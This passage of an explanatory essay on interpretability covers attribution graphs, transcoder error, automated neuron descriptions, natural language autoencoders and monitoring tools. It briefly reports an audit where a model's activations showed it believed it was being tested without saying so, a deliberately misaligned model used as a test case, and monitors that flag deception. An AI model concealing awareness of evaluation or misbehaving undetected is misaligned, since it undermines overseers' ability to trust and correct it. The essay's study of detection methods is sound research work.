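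The difference appears when the input changes and the error term stays fixed. At an input of 4, the component returns 16, the doubling replacement returns 8 + 3 = 11, and the empty replacement returns 9. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point by comparing the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. They do not offer the exact match as evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

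A more informative measure is how much of the explanation depends on the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw the local model as an attribution graph, in which error terms are nodes that influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms. Their replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term.

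On one example prompt, the cross-layer and per-layer versions had similar completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Path length could account for most of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If each step keeps about 80 per cent of the influence, 2.3 steps keep 0.8^2.3, or about 60 per cent. If each keeps 78 per cent, 3.7 steps keep about 40 per cent. This calculation is rough because the numbers come from different prompts, but it suggests that the cross-layer version may score better because its explanations have fewer steps. The missing steps might be part of the model's actual computation.

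Sometimes error terms make up nearly all of the relevant part of a graph. Haiku refused one prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

### Perturbing the model and its replacement

Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanisms by changing features and checking whether the original model responded as the graph predicted. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation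 into paths more than the precise account of what happens along them.

They also compared predicted and actual effects for many pairs of features on 20 prompts. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are larger. But a rank correlation could be perfect even if every predicted effect were ten times too small, so it does not show that the predicted effects match the actual ones within a tolerance.

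Their broadest test applies the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model, then compares the resulting changes in activations. One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies a squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, however the change is scaled, so most of the error at this layer is in the direction of the change. The errors compound over further layers, and the size of the change can become very inaccurate. Larger transcoders matched the size less accurately, even though they reconstruct activations better.

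Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine scores. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest transcoders it then grew somewhat faster. One would expect this if a per-layer transcoder copies each step more closely but needs more steps.

Several choices make these tests easier to pass. With attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so only the indirect effects really test it. When testing whole groups of features, Ameisen and colleagues usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, which are never negative. They suggest this is because each intervention captures only part of a mechanism.

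The attention heads are not rebuilt. In a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model's answer, "Sally", came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting part, which is why a head attended to that earlier word.

Two 2026 measurements described earlier, on the testbed with known features and on GPT-2, also show that a transcoder can have low error on ordinary data and still differ from the layer it copies.

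### Predicting a neuron from its description

A sparse feature is still a list of numbers, so the next stage is to describe it in words. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, automated this for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 passages of text and a neuron's activation on each token, and asked for a short description. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and some text, and had it predict the activation on each token. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The prediction step is close to the reconstruction map ρ in the definition of compositional faithfulness, with a language model turning the term, here the description, back into a function.

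Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves at least 36 per cent of the variance unexplained. Correlation also ignores scale. If the real activations are 0, 0, 5 and 10 and the predictions are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the correlation is 1 even though the largest error is 9.

By the earlier bound, the combined error of the two stages is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Suppose someone predicts a transcoder's output from descriptions of its features with a correlation of 0.8, which would be very good. The error is then at least √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the output's variation. The transcoder for the 18-layer model has its own error of about 0.34, so the total could be about 0.94. Always predicting the average output would give an error of 1. If the two errors are unrelated, the total is about 0.69, which is still far too large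 for the layer to count as rebuilt.

Ameisen and colleagues say that their interpretations of features are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active. Addition was a rare case where they could check, because they could plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from samples of ordinary text. For example, they had taken a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one fits 37 + 58.

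Scoring methods have multiplied since 2023. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces an open-source system for writing descriptions of sparse features and five new ways to score them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) return to neurons, testing descriptions in several ways, including simulating a neuron's activity and writing new inputs for it. They conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. They also group the small circuits around each neuron into "modes", so that a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things can have a description for each.

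Predicting when a neuron is active covers only half of what it does. The other half is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream when active. Anyone with the weights can look this vector up, but a description such as "active on references to Colorado" doesn't contain it.

### Turning activations into text and back

Newer methods describe the whole activation at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

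Anthropic explains the choice of reward in a summary for general readers. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't directly check whether a description is correct, but they can measure whether the activation can be reconstructed from it. An older approach, *LatentQA*, instead trains a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. This requires labels, and the ones it uses are generated approximations.

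A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that the text is true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "cat" whenever the activation represents a dog, and "dog" whenever it represents a cat, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The reconstructions would be perfect even though every description was false. The two models could also learn a code in word order or punctuation that means nothing to a reader.

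A true text can also be uninformative. If the verbaliser reproduces the passage that the model was processing, the reconstructor can process it again and produce nearly the same activation, but the reader would learn nothing about how the model represents the passage. The reconstructor can do this because it starts as a copy of the model, so the reconstruction map is as complicated as the thing we want to explain.

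Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward text that is faithful or easy to interpret, and they use other evidence to argue that the text is informative. Across three Claude models, the descriptions grew more informative during training, for instance by mentioning a user's occupation when it could be inferred from the conversation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model believed it was being tested when it had not said so. The team also checked its case studies with independent methods. Automated investigators given these descriptions were better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. This is good evidence that the text is often useful, and it makes it unlikely that the descriptions are entirely a private code, but it does not show that any particular sentence is true.

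Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a model to take a direction in the residual stream and write text that strongly activates it. This avoids having to trust a description, because anyone can run the original model on the text and measure the cosine similarity between its activations and the direction. For the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6, the generated texts matched held-out activations better than the natural language autoencoder or a search of existing text did. They also activated 89 per cent of the sparse-autoencoder features held out from training.

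The check confirms that the text produces the activation, but the reader still has to work out what the activation represents. If a sentence about the Eiffel Tower activates a direction, the direction might represent Paris, towers, tourism or the letter E. Several examples would narrow this down, but the reader would again have to choose a description that fits them all. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the activation, so matching its direction isn't enough to reconstruct it.

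A third approach predicts activations from properties whose meanings are fixed before the fitting starts, which leaves no room for a private code. Chrupała (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, does this for text and speech models, using properties such as syntax, vocabulary and the speaker's identity. Researchers more often train a classifier to detect a property from the activations, which can succeed even if the property accounts for very little of them. For example, if one of a hundred equally varying coordinates indicates whether a sentence is negative, a classifier can be right every time, but knowing the property explains only 1 per cent of the variance. Chrupała found that syntax and vocabulary each contributed something to the reconstruction that the other did not.

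Rebuilding an activation with any of these methods is also different from rebuilding a component. An activation is the value produced by one input, while a component is a rule that applies to every input. Suppose one text correctly describes the activation before a layer as "the number 7" and another correctly describes the activation after it as "the number 14". The layer might double its input or add 7. To satisfy the definition of Gauderis and colleagues, someone would have to state the rule that leads from the first text to the second and check it on other inputs.

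### Reconstruction and causal role

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 and determines the model's answer. The second is 10 or −10, and no later component uses it. A dictionary that captures only the second coordinate has a relative squared error of 1/101, or about 1 per cent, but loses the information that determines the answer. Capturing only the first coordinate preserves the answer, even though the error is about 99 per cent.

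*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Guide Labs, makes a more general form of this objection, which is that a sparse feature can help to reconstruct an activation even if the model does not use that feature in its computation. The paper cites findings that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different features, and that random baselines match fully trained autoencoders on some tests, including tests that edit the model's behaviour.

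The paper's definition of faithfulness, introduced earlier, tests predicted effects instead. Let Δ be the actual change in the score of an output token, and Δ̂ the change that the explanation predicts. For every intervention in the stated family, the two must satisfy

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is the tolerance. If the explanation predicts that removing the concept "sports" will lower the score of "goal" by 2.0, and it falls by 1.7, the explanation passes at ξ = 0.5 and fails at 0.2. Reconstruction error doesn't appear in this condition.

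The paper argues that methods applied after training cannot guarantee such agreement, because nothing in training pushed the model to use the variables in the explanation. The agreement can still exist, and Ameisen and colleagues tried to measure it with perturbation tests. They found a fair amount close to the perturbation and much less further away. However, setting features to negative multiples of their values would break the paper's other condition, which limits interventions to states that occurred in training.

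Olah instead distinguishes between autoencoders and transcoders. An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, so if its features are understandable and account for the activation, they may be awkward to work with but won't mislead anyone. A transcoder describes a computation, so it can be readable and accurate on ordinary data but work differently from the model, as in the example of the transcoder that memorised a repeated input. I think this is right as long as researchers use autoencoder features only to say what information is present. Once they say that the model acts on a feature, the objection from Guide Labs applies to autoencoders too.

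Guide Labs' own solution is to build the explanation into the model. Its language model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of concepts just before the output, and each token's score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. The predicted effect of changing the concepts is therefore exact (ξ = 0). But this guarantee covers only the concept layer, which holds about 4 per cent of the parameters, and Guide Labs says it does not claim to make the rest of the network understandable.

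Exact agreement doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate. In an example from the paper, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The numerical predictions of what happens when the variable is changed are still correct, but the label omits the gender information. The paper therefore requires separate evidence that the description is accurate.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

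Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses mainly on fully explaining a network's mechanisms. The team had aimed to decompose a model into interpretable components and describe how they interact to produce its behaviour, which is close to compositional faithfulness for a whole model. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

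Some of the reasons concern urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents. These reasons don't affect whether a complete account is possible, but Lindsey also reports that such an account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

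A monitor has a lower standard to meet than an explanation of a component. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a description mentions deception can be useful even if other details in the description are wrong, as long as it catches enough real cases and raises few false alarms. Measuring how often it does each doesn't require rebuilding a layer.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by results.

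Cammarata is more hopeful about full accounts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early, after misreading evidence from an old image model. In an improved version of that model, Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. As a working hypothesis, the essay extends this claim to most neurons in language models. If the hypothesis is correct, researchers could avoid the sparse replacement layer and its reconstruction error, and would only have to show that their descriptions predict what the neurons do.
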